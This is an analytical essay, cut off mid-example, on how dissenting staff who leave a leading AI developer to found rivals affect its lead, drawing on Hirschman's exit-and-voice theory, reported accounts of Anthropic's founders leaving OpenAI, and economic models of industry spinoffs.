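# Departing dissenters who found rival AI developers, and what they do to a frontier lead

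## Exit, voice and the idea of a single AI leader

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Few companies can afford to do this. One of them, Anthropic, began when a group of people left another, OpenAI, because they disagreed with its direction.

Suppose one AI developer is ahead of all the others, and some of its staff think its leadership is being reckless or is wrong. They can stay and argue, or they can leave, and a few of them may be able to raise enough money to compete. The developer can try to prevent this through accommodation, which means giving dissenters enough influence over decisions that they choose to stay. Whether a leader can stay ahead without accommodation matters beyond the company, because some proposals for getting safely through the arrival of advanced AI rely on one developer keeping a long lead.

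Such disagreement is now widespread. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models are safe to release. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff also disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some fear that executives will put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

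### Why some people want one clear leader

A lead is the amount of time by which the most capable developer is ahead of its nearest rival. Time is a useful unit because it shows how long the leader could pause without losing its lead. If the nearest rival needs nine months to reach the leader's present level, the leader can stop for six months to test and repair its models and still be three months ahead, provided the rival doesn't speed up. A developer with a two-week lead could not stop for that long and stay ahead. The situation is unipolar when one developer or project is so far ahead that its choices settle how advanced AI arrives, and multipolar when none is.

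*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the case for a single leader, with many reservations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. When several projects compete, each has a reason to build new capabilities before the others do, which can crowd out work on safety. Merging the projects removes the competitors. A merged project might also move faster, because it would pool everyone's computing power, and so gain a longer lead over China. Going faster now could then mean less racing overall, since the project could afford to slow down later, between human-level and superintelligent AI, when Forethought thinks safety work is particularly valuable. This part of the argument is about countries, but the same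 reasoning applies to a company and its nearest rival.

There are other arguments for having fewer developers. One large project may be easier to protect from spies than several smaller ones. And if any developer might build a dangerous system by accident, each additional developer adds to the risk.

Forethought does not endorse the conclusion. Its tentative best guess is that merging Western projects would be bad on balance because it would concentrate too much power. It adds that regulation could reduce racing between companies, and that competition sometimes improves safety, for instance when companies scrutinise each other's models or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of working papers on the idea that governments should develop AGI together, takes a more favourable view of a single project.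 One Forethought note on that idea tentatively concludes that such a project is both feasible and desirable.

An older version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Its appeal is that it could solve coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom also thinks a singleton could plausibly arise if a breakthrough in AI gave one agency a decisive lead, because the agency could use its technology to stop others from catching up. A frontier developer is much less than a singleton, but a long enough lead is one way it might become one, or the core of one.

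### The leader as a single will

All of this reasoning relies on the unitary-actor assumption, that a leading organisation decides and acts as if it were one person. Forethought describes centralisation as several "blobs" merging into one bigger blob. In its discussion of racing, it says little about what happens inside the bigger blob, except that teams there might still race each other. The encyclopedia entry on singletons on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explicitly requires humanity to "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

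The idea of a single AI leader is often a harmless simplification. Every organisation contains disagreement, and most still make decisions. Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

But the assumption can fail in two ways that matter for a lead. First, the people who want caution may lose the internal argument, so that the organisation has a lead but doesn't use it to be cautious. Forethought makes a similar point when it warns that a project set up to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, however far ahead it was. Second, the organisation may reach a clear decision, but the losing side may then resign and found a rival developer. That increases the number of developers, which the argument for a single leader treats as fixed once the merging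 is over.

Bostrom's definition rules out this second failure, because a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, including internal ones. Companies have nothing like this power over their staff, who can resign. Bostrom also sees danger in the lack of an exit. In a world of many states, some people might emigrate from a badly run state, and other states might overtake it. Processes like these limit the damage from a failing state, but a bad singleton would face none of them. By this reasoning, the departures that threaten a developer's lead are also a safeguard against a leader that has gone wrong.

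### Hirschman's theory of exit and voice

The standard account of what discontented members do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which deals with firms, organisations and states in decline and what might bring them back. A person who dislikes what is happening can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things by argument, protest or vote, which he called voice. In a later article, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) complained that economists had been so taken with competition that they disregarded voice, while political scientists had neglected exit.

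Managers can learn from either exit or voice that something is wrong. Exit shows up in the figures, as lost sales or falling membership. It is hard to dispute, but managers have to guess at the cause. Hirschman thought exit could help a firm recover only if its customers were a mixture of alert ones, whose departure raises the alarm, and inert ones, whose continued spending gives the firm time to fix the problem. If every customer is alert, the firm goes under before it can react. Voice comes with reasons, but it takes time and effort, and managers can ignore it.

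Exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first and would be the most forceful critics, but they are also the first to leave if there is a good alternative. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. Shippers who might have fought for a better service switched to lorries, and because the railway could fall back on public money, losing their business put little pressure on its managers to improve.

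Something similar could happen at an AI developer with generous investors. If the staff most troubled by its conduct leave, those who remain are on average more content with it, and the leadership faces less opposition. Hirschman thought that when a small society splits after a quarrel, the group that stays behind probably just feels satisfaction, a "good riddance" reaction. He expected a more constructive response when people left for a better-managed group, since the group they left then had a reason to improve. Departures may therefore make a leading developer act more like the single will that the argument above assumes. But it also loses skilled people and perhaps gains a new rival.

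The option to exit can also support voice while people have not yet used it, because a manager has more reason to listen to somebody who could plausibly go elsewhere. Hirschman found this idea in eighteenth-century writing about money. Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, welcomed the bill of exchange because it let merchants send their wealth abroad without leaving a trace, and rulers who could no longer seize it had to govern more wisely. AI researchers can take their skill with them, and the best of them are very scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described pay packages that reached hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and the leverage that this gave them over their employers. Researchers and other employees at OpenAI told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working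 with lawmakers.

It is unclear how much of that shift the staff caused. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi also reported that executives were adapting to a political backlash against AI. In the same period, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent has limits.

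Hirschman's third concept, loyalty, is an attachment to the organisation that delays exit. Loyal members stay longer than a comparison of the alternatives would justify because they hope to fix the organisation's problems, and they use voice in the meantime. When they threaten to leave, people take the threat seriously because they know leaving would be hard for them. If their loyalty were complete, nobody would believe the threat.

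The book gives another reason for staying, and it fits AI unusually well. When an organisation's actions affect everybody, leaving gives only partial relief. A customer can get away from a bad brand of toothpaste by switching, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Similarly, a researcher who believes that a developer may cause a catastrophe can't escape it by changing jobs. People may therefore stay to prevent something worse, sometimes for too long, or they may leave and fight the organisation from outside, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did in 2026 when he resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices.

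Hirschman later acknowledged that he had treated exit as generally costless unless loyalty held a person back, and voice as typically costly, although exit can be expensive for other reasons too. This correction matters a great deal for someone who wants to start an AI company. The exit cost, meaning everything a leaver must give up or raise to start a rival, includes money, computing power, staff and forfeited pay.

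### When the leaver builds the competitor

Hirschman's discontented customer usually goes to a competitor that already exists. In his railway example, shippers switched to lorries that were already running. A dissenter who leaves to found an AI company creates a new competitor, a case that Hirschman's 1970 theory covers less fully.

The 1978 article gets closer by drawing on anthropology. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, people unhappy with a chief would join another band they believed was better managed. The Kayapó, also of central Brazil, required the losers of a formal fight to leave the village, and these groups seemed willing to live on their own. Hirschman suggested that where unoccupied land can support those who leave, exit stays attractive and no large central authority emerges. The habit of leaving also reinforces itself, because people who can always leave have little need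 to develop ways of settling disputes by argument.

He was careful not to present this as a law. Other scholars had plausibly used the same abundance of land to explain slavery, arguing that where labourers could easily leave, landowners had a motive to hold them by force. The societies that kept splitting also proved weaker than larger, centralised ones that did not let people leave.

The counterpart of free land in AI would be investors' money and rentable computing power. If founders can get both, leading developers will probably keep splitting; otherwise, most dissenters will have to settle for voice or a job elsewhere. In AI, though, splitting doesn't end the conflict as it did in Hirschman's account, where the two groups went off and fed themselves separately. A new AI company wants the same chips, customers and researchers as the old one, so the two compete.

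A spinoff is a company whose founders left another company in the same industry, for whatever reason, and the company they left is its parent. A breakaway developer is a spinoff that builds competing AI models and whose founders left over a disagreement. Economists have modelled how disagreement produces spinoffs.

Most people who leave a frontier AI developer never start their own. Some leave the industry, like Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly and went on to run a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI. Others move to an existing rival. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that Leike had joined Anthropic that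 same month, in a role that sounded almost identical to his old one.

A leaver can also start a company that doesn't compete with their former employer in its main line of work. In 2017, Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues left OpenAI without a public quarrel to start a company, later called Covariant, that sold software for warehouse robots. Finally, a leaver can start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did.

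Departing dissenters add a developer to the race only if they found a competing company. A move like Leike's, to an established rival, leaves the number of developers unchanged but can still shorten the lead, perhaps sooner than a new company would, because the rival already has models and computing power. A newcomer's effect on the lead depends on how close it gets. If the leader is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival, a breakaway developer that gets within nine months cuts the lead to nine. One that never gets closer than twenty months leaves the lead at twelve, but adds another company with a reason to hurry. The departures may also slow the leader down, which shortens the lead even if no rival gains from them.

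## How Anthropic's founders came to leave OpenAI

Anthropic's founders argued with OpenAI's leaders for about three years before they left at the end of 2020. They won several of those arguments, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made concessions to keep them. In Hirschman's terms, they used voice and backed it with threats of exit. They left when they could not get a permanent say over what the company released.

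Anthropic's founders had helped build OpenAI's lead. The central figure was Dario Amodei, who had a doctorate in biophysics and joined OpenAI from Google in 2016. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale, so bigger models are smarter. His argument pushed OpenAI towards large language models, which learn to write by training on huge amounts of text. He was a driving force behind two of them, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and rose to vice president of research.

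The journalist Kevin Roose published the fullest account of the split in The Atlantic on 29 September 2026, when he was also writing a book, *The AGI Chronicles*. He interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat records. 龙 summarised his findings for a Chinese financial news site in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, and 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) is a second Chinese summary. Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, told the story earlier in 2026 in a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. The two journalists agree on the outline but differ on some important details, including what Amodei asked for at the end.

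### The "Countries" plan

Hagey traces the first disagreement to early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI. Amodei was sharing a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy linked to effective altruism and later sat on OpenAI's board. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, visited often. Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell the American public what was coming. Amodei thought they should tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Years later, Brockman came to see this conversation as an early sign of what divides OpenAI and Anthropic.

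The first serious quarrel was about money. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, was pulling back, and OpenAI needed another source of funds. That autumn, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the laboratory could help AI companies coordinate with each other, and eventually with the US government, as a step towards international coordination. According to To Vima, the presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei regarded the idea as close to treason and considered resigning.

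Roose heard a similar story from five people. In his version, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, came up with a "Countries" plan to auction the rights to OpenAI's future technology to governments. They reasoned that AGI would matter so much for national security that governments would eventually take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights now and use the money to build it.

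In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object to the plan. He wrote that it would make an arms race worse, could lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. According to 凤凰网, he also argued that if OpenAI traded future access to AGI for money, it would struggle to show that it was working for all of humanity, as it had promised.

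OpenAI denies the central claim. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered turning itself into an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. That collaboration may be close to the leaders' first idea, which 凤凰网 summarizes as an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks, much like the joint government project that Forethought has studied. The two accounts differ on whether this idea then turned into a plan to sell AGI. Five witnesses and an email from the time make it hard to believe that nobody proposed a sale, but OpenAI's denial could still be accurate if it covers only what the company decided and not what two executives proposed.

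OpenAI dropped the plan once Microsoft emerged as an investor. Amodei got the result he wanted, but the leadership may have dropped the plan only because they had found the money elsewhere. He had little reason to think they would reject a similar idea the next time they were short of funds.

### Promises and quarrels about who was in charge

Amodei already had doubts about how Brockman and Sutskever managed people. Earlier in 2017, Musk had asked them for a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel, and one of the people fired later co-founded Anthropic.

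Musk left in early 2018 and Altman took charge. Altman and Amodei both thought that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not run the company, and Altman agreed. Amodei later learned from Brockman that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt that the two promises conflicted, though Altman could have kept both, since being able to dismiss the chief executive isn't the same as running the company.

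The next dispute was about language models. Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, then research director, refused to let him. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei listed the reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. According to To Vima, Radford was mortified and felt that senior executives were using his preferences to fight each other. A New York Times profile of Dario Amodei, summarised in 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), adds that he repeatedly told Altman he would resign unless Brockman stayed off the project. The Times's sources were two people who knew of the exchanges.

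Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. Amodei's threat to leave worked, as Hirschman's theory would suggest, because OpenAI needed him for its most promising research. But he used it to get a colleague excluded from a project, and it is unclear from the accounts why that would have made the models safer.

Some colleagues were already uneasy about how much authority Amodei wanted. In December 2018 Joshua Achiam, a researcher, urged Altman not to make Amodei the company's chief ethics officer. Achiam thought that people with different views should share the oversight, perhaps with outside experts, so that the head of research would not both write the rules and judge whether he was following them. According to sources in the Times profile, as reported by 凤凰网, the two men later argued heatedly, and Amodei raised his voice and insisted that nobody was better suited to the post.

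Credit was another source of conflict. Amodei told people that Altman played down his role, and he was annoyed when Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, because Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman planned to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him. The following year he asked to be promoted to vice president of research, and Altman agreed. That November, Altman emailed the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei would agree "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

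That sentence in the email amounts to a limit on voice, and the arrangement held for only a few months. Altman then accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. He said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman meant. When Altman denied having said it, the Amodeis began shouting at him. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman's review accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. She answered it point by point, and the row became so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

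### The promise to stop competing

A more substantial dispute concerned OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles that the company published in 2018. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. As an example of when this might apply, the charter gave a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The purpose of the promise was to avoid a race in the last stage of development.

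A breakaway developer adds a competitor to the race, whereas this stop-and-assist clause promised that OpenAI would drop out and help a rival that was safe enough and close enough to building AGI. The promise was loose, because the charter left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge to decide whether a rival met those conditions.

In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Amodei worried that the contract would make it impossible for OpenAI to keep its promise to assist a safer project. The most likely way to assist such a project was to let it acquire OpenAI, so he wanted the contract to state that Microsoft could not veto an acquisition. If Microsoft had a veto, OpenAI could still slow down or share its research, but it would need Microsoft's permission to merge with the safer project. Microsoft would have an obvious reason to refuse if the buyer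 was one of its competitors.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. In 龙's summary of Roose, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had rejected the condition. Amodei became convinced that Altman had either given it up to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied to him. In 凤凰网's slightly different version, Altman agreed to deal with the matter, left it out of the contract, and let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman says he does not remember the dispute. Neither summary includes Microsoft's account of the negotiation, which could settle what Altman asked for.

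A similar argument arose in 2020 over GPT-3. OpenAI was starting to offer the model to outside customers through an API, which let their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers were approved for the private test. Altman sent him a list, but Amodei later said he had found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned. He suspected that managers were adding customers without the usual review, for commercial reasons. But Altman may have sent an old list by mistake, and the summaries don't say who added the extra names. By then Amodei was keeping a record of times he believed Altman had misled him, and he added the list to it.

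Amodei's allies could still stop things they disliked. When Altman suggested letting the rapper Kanye West try GPT-3, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy head and later a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that West was behaving erratically, and the invitation went no further. One person who had spoken with Amodei told Roose that there was a new crisis every day, and that without an outburst from Amodei, Altman would do something else reckless within 24 hours. That description is hostile to Altman, but it also shows how much effort it had come to take to influence OpenAI from within, since the group could win one argument and have to start again the next day.

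### The terms for staying

By 2019, Amodei was thinking about leaving OpenAI. He wrote to colleagues that its progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked with him on how models improve with size, asked why they did not start their own company and bring along the people who cared about safety.

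During 2020 the Amodeis gathered a circle of like-minded colleagues, with private Slack channels. Their supporters saw them as the people at OpenAI who took the risks of AI most seriously. Others found them cliquish. A former colleague told Roose that Dario Amodei would cut arguments short by declaring one option morally right, which infuriated people outside the safety teams. Managers began to suspect that he was using safety as a reason to claim decisions for himself, while he believed that they would overrule any safety measure that got in the way of revenue.

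Before Amodei left OpenAI, he gave Altman a list of conditions for staying. In Roose's account, the crucial one was a veto over new product releases for the safety team, which Amodei led. Amodei thought Altman would probably refuse but hoped the demand would push Altman to compromise, according to 龙. Hagey describes a meeting at Amodei's house, where Altman had gone to ask him to stay. Amodei insisted there on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman, according to To Vima's text.

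These demands are compatible and make more sense together. A safety team's veto is weak if the chief executive can replace the team's head or reorganise the team. The chief executive can't easily do either if that head reports to the board. Together, the conditions would have put Amodei beyond Altman's control in deciding what OpenAI could sell, and would probably have left Brockman with a smaller role or none.

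While Amodei was still negotiating his terms for staying, the seven future founders met in a secret Slack channel they named "BATNA". The name is short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", meaning what a negotiator will do if the talks fail. A negotiator with a good alternative can ask for more. In the channel, the seven discussed which researchers to take, where to find money, how many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) they would need, and what to call the company. They were working out how hard it would be to leave and how to make it easier.

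OpenAI's alternative was to carry on without them, and it chose that over the veto.

### The terms for leaving

Once it was clear that Altman would not agree, the group hired lawyers. Daniela Amodei led the negotiations, which the founders called "the Divorce". 龙 reports four main terms. For a few weeks, the founders could recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted, but for a year after that they could not poach any more. They could take some internal research documents. Both sides promised not to disparage each other in public.

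The arrangement on staff let Anthropic hire openly at the start, when it most needed people who already knew how to train large models. OpenAI accepted some immediate losses in return for a year to rebuild its teams without another wave of recruiting. The terms did not bar the group from building competing models.

The founders and their former colleagues had agreed not to criticise each other in public, which may also have affected the public record. For several years outsiders heard mostly a general account that the split was about safety, and many of the details about lists, contracts and shouting matches came out only in 2026. The founders may still have fully believed the general account.

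In December 2020, near the end of an online all-staff meeting at OpenAI, Altman gave the floor to Amodei, who announced that he and six others were leaving to set up an organisation focused on safety. The chat filled with shocked messages, and people asked who would train GPT-4. Clark typed "I love you all". Then OpenAI removed all seven from the meeting, cancelled their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. Hagey counts more departures, the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others, probably including people who left in the following weeks.

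A few hours later the seven held their first video call as a new company. They had no work computers, chips or data, and no name yet. They wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, after a fable in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about sparrows who look for an owl to help them before working out how to control one, but somebody already owned the web address. They kept what they had learned from GPT-2 and GPT-3 about how to build a large language model and what tended to go wrong.

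In his 2021 outline for Anthropic, Amodei described a safety research laboratory of about 50 people, and he estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. Anthropic's first funding round that year raised $124 million, according to 凤凰网, little more than 1% of that sum. In a long memo during his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei had distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which research the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, so even his ideal laboratory would have needed something to sell.

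### Safety, trust or power

Early on, the founders said they left because OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough, and there is good evidence for that explanation. Amodei's email of December 2017 opposed the "Countries" plan on ethical grounds, well before the worst of the personal quarrels. The stop-and-assist dispute is perhaps better evidence, because if OpenAI had acted on that clause, it would have handed its work to another project and Amodei would probably have lost much of his influence. Someone who cared only about power would have had little reason to fight for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* also notes that Hagey found plenty of support for the safety explanation, although her article is best known for the personal side of the story.

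But safety concerns don't explain the anger about Obama or the request for equal publicity, and they explain the exclusion of Brockman only if one accepts Amodei's view that Brockman was reckless. Hagey concludes that ordinary corporate struggles over power and credit were among the causes. Some people at OpenAI privately describe the Amodeis as hungry for power and skilled at presenting their ambition as virtue. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) compares the leading AI companies to empires, each of which justifies its expansion by pointing to a worse rival. On that view, the split was mostly a contest for control of a technology that both camps intended to build.

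A third explanation, which Amodei has come to emphasise, is distrust of Altman. By 2020 he saw Altman as a manipulator who told different people different things. When OpenAI made a deal with the US Defense Department in 2026, he wrote to Anthropic's staff that the episode fitted "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman".

Amodei's loss of trust in Altman best explains the timing. The two sides had disagreed about safety since at least 2017, and Amodei had stayed because he could get promises from Altman. After the Microsoft contract and the customer list, he put little trust in those promises. Another one could not solve the problem, so he asked for formal powers. Somebody who wanted power for its own sake would have asked for the same thing, which makes the explanations hard to separate. The veto would have been both the bid for control that Altman's colleagues saw and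 the necessary safeguard that Amodei's colleagues saw.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute. The two companies are direct competitors, and both were preparing to go public when these accounts appeared. Amodei declined an interview for the New York Times profile. The emails from 2017 and 2019 deserve more weight than remembered conversations, and they contain evidence of both the ethical objection and the struggle over status.

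### Whether the veto would have kept them

A veto alone would probably not have kept Amodei at OpenAI. He had won concessions before, in early 2018, during the row over language models, and in November 2019, and a new quarrel followed each time. He also had other conditions in 2020, and he would still have refused to work with Brockman whatever powers the safety team held. By the time he made the demand, he already had a group of co-founders and a plan.

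Some evidence suggests that the group could have been persuaded to stay. Amodei remained for a year or so after Kaplan suggested a new company, so he had probably not given up on OpenAI, and he reportedly hoped for a compromise. A formal veto would also have been different in kind from the earlier concessions, because it would not have depended on Altman's goodwill each time. If OpenAI had granted the whole package, with a line to the board and no Brockman, the group might well have stayed. But dissenters are harder to accommodate when their complaint is partly about their colleagues. Brockman was a founder and would have been the obvious loser, so he might have left instead.

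It is difficult to say how much the veto would have hurt OpenAI. It applied to releases, so OpenAI could have gone on training better models, and its lead in capability would not have shrunk directly. But the veto could have hurt its funding, because OpenAI needed customers and investors to pay for larger models, and an unreleased product attracts neither. Amodei's safety team had already held up Microsoft's $1 billion by months because it feared, before OpenAI had begun to train GPT-3, that the model might reach the level of AGI, according to a report by The Information that 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translated. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI. Altman had some reason to fear the effect of a veto if the team could already cause such a delay without one.

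The people asking for the veto were also building the models. They wanted GPT-3 to succeed, and Amodei accepted in his memo that even a public-good company should do some business, so they might have used the veto rarely. This overlap of roles had troubled Achiam in 2018, because the head of research would have been judging his own team's products. A panel with several viewpoints and some outsiders, as Achiam had suggested, would have taken less authority from Altman than a veto for Amodei. It might have satisfied those who mainly wanted a check on commercial pressure. It would have satisfied Amodei less if he still believed that nobody was better suited to the job.

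OpenAI also had to weigh the veto against what it would lose by refusing, and in 2020 that loss looked smaller than it does now. Refusing meant losing some of its best researchers to a laboratory that had no chips and planned to employ about 50 people. Anthropic has since grown into a competitor on OpenAI's level, but its founders did not plan for that, and Altman had little reason to expect it.

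## The case that unheeded dissent breaks up a lead

OpenAI turned down Amodei's terms, and its former staff became its competitors. There is an argument that any leading developer that overrules its best people should expect the same. A developer is ahead mainly because its researchers know how to do things that researchers elsewhere have not yet worked out. Those researchers disagree with their managers, and with each other, about strategy and safety. Overruling them gives them a reason to found a rival, and the more successful the developer is, the more willing investors are to back them. If all of this is true, a single leader can't keep a long lead while ignoring dissent.

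Frontier AI developers are too few and too young for their history alone to test this argument. But economists have studied the same process in older industries, especially American carmaking and chipmaking, where hundreds of companies started and most disappeared.

### Know-how that leaves with people

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the phone company AT&T, originated almost all the silicon technology behind the integrated circuit, a complete electronic circuit on one piece of silicon. But Texas Instruments in Dallas and Fairchild Semiconductor in California invented the integrated circuit itself. According to *From Bell Labs to Silicon Valley* (The Electrochemical Society Interface, 2007), the technology reached Fairchild largely through a failed company that William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, had founded after leaving Bell Labs.

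The economist Klepper (2007) recounts in *Silicon Valley* that Shockley was an excellent judge of talent but a terrible manager. He gave up on silicon transistors in favour of a device he had invented, which proved hard to manufacture. In 1957 eight of his leading employees left and founded Fairchild to make the transistors he had abandoned.

This knowledge also spread through AT&T itself, which was under antitrust pressure and so licensed its patents liberally and held symposia to teach other companies about transistors. For a spinoff, though, experience inside a good company seems to have mattered a great deal. Of the 91 chip spinoffs Klepper traced, 21 reached the industry's top 20, and all 21 had a founder who had worked at a top-20 company. The founders may have learned something there, or the best companies may simply have hired people who would have done well anywhere. Either way,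 the parent loses an asset to a competitor when such people leave.

At least some AI know-how moves with people in the same way, as it did when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. But a lead in AI also depends on computing power and data, which departing staff can't take with them, so a frontier developer probably loses a smaller share of its lead when people leave than a chip company did in the 1960s.

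### Why talking does not settle it

Of the thirteen spinoffs that produced leading makes in the early American car industry, nine began when senior engineers or managers fell out with their employer over what to build or how to run the company, according to *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005). In most of the important cases, the employer had turned down the founders' idea. The founders had not usually kept a good idea secret to exploit it themselves.

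A theory in which disagreement produces spinoffs has to explain why talking doesn't resolve the disagreement. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational people who start from the same assumptions, and know each other's conclusions, must reach the same conclusion. A manager who hears that an equally able colleague disagrees has learned something about the colleague's evidence, and should move towards the colleague's view. The colleague should do the same, and if they keep talking they end up agreeing.

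Klepper and Thompson offered one in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009), which they published in a journal the following year. In their model, a firm must choose a strategy, x, without knowing the best strategy, θ. The value of the firm is

A − (θ − x)²

where A is what the firm would be worth if it chose perfectly. Because the formula squares the error, one large mistake costs more than several small ones. Each manager receives different, imperfect evidence about θ. In every period the managers tell each other honestly what they think the best strategy is, and the firm adopts a weighted average of their views. A manager's weight is his influence over the decision.

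Suppose a manager thinks the best strategy differs from the firm's by some gap. He expects the firm to be worth less than it would be under his strategy, and the shortfall is the square of that gap. His uncertainty about θ lowers his estimate of both strategies equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. He leaves once the squared gap reaches k, the exit cost of starting his own firm.

Klepper and Thompson make the disagreement last by assuming that one manager knows more than his colleagues realise. He starts out better informed and gets more precise evidence, but the others give his views no more weight than anyone else's. He knows his evidence is better and gives it extra weight, so he and his colleagues reach different conclusions even after hearing the same opinions. Klepper and Thompson took this assumption from their case studies, in which many of the people in charge had too narrow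 a background to judge new ideas.

The assumption makes the dissenter right more often than his colleagues. Klepper and Thompson concede that the superior performance of spinoffs is "virtually built into the model", so that result is not evidence that dissenters deserve to win. A manager who merely overrates his own judgement would leave for the same reasons, and economists have also built models that assume such overconfidence.

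In the model, a split is more likely when the dissenter is better informed, and less likely when he has more influence or when leaving costs more. Clearer evidence doesn't change the chance that a firm will ever split, but it makes managers respond more strongly to early results, so any split tends to happen sooner. Better safety tests may therefore fail to keep a developer's staff together, and may make a split happen earlier.

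Everyone in this model wants the firm to be as valuable as possible, and they disagree only about how to achieve that. Their views slowly converge as evidence builds up, so a firm that gets through its middle years becomes less likely to split. Disagreements about values need not shrink this way. Two researchers could agree that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of disaster but disagree about whether to release it, and further tests confirming the 1% would not bring them closer. OpenAI had both kinds of quarrel. How dangerous GPT-3 might be was a factual question that was resolved with time, whereas Amodei's objection to selling AGI to governments was largely moral.

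Klepper and Thompson's theory describes dissenters who want to do something new. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, extended it to employees who found a company to continue what their employer is abandoning. Anthropic's founders partly fit this description, since one of their complaints was that OpenAI was making it impossible to keep a promise in its own charter.

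### A constructed example

In an invented example of how influence and exit cost work together, a developer's possible strategies lie on a scale of caution. One senior researcher wants 7 and the rest of the leadership wants 3. The exit cost is 10, in the same units as the squared gap.

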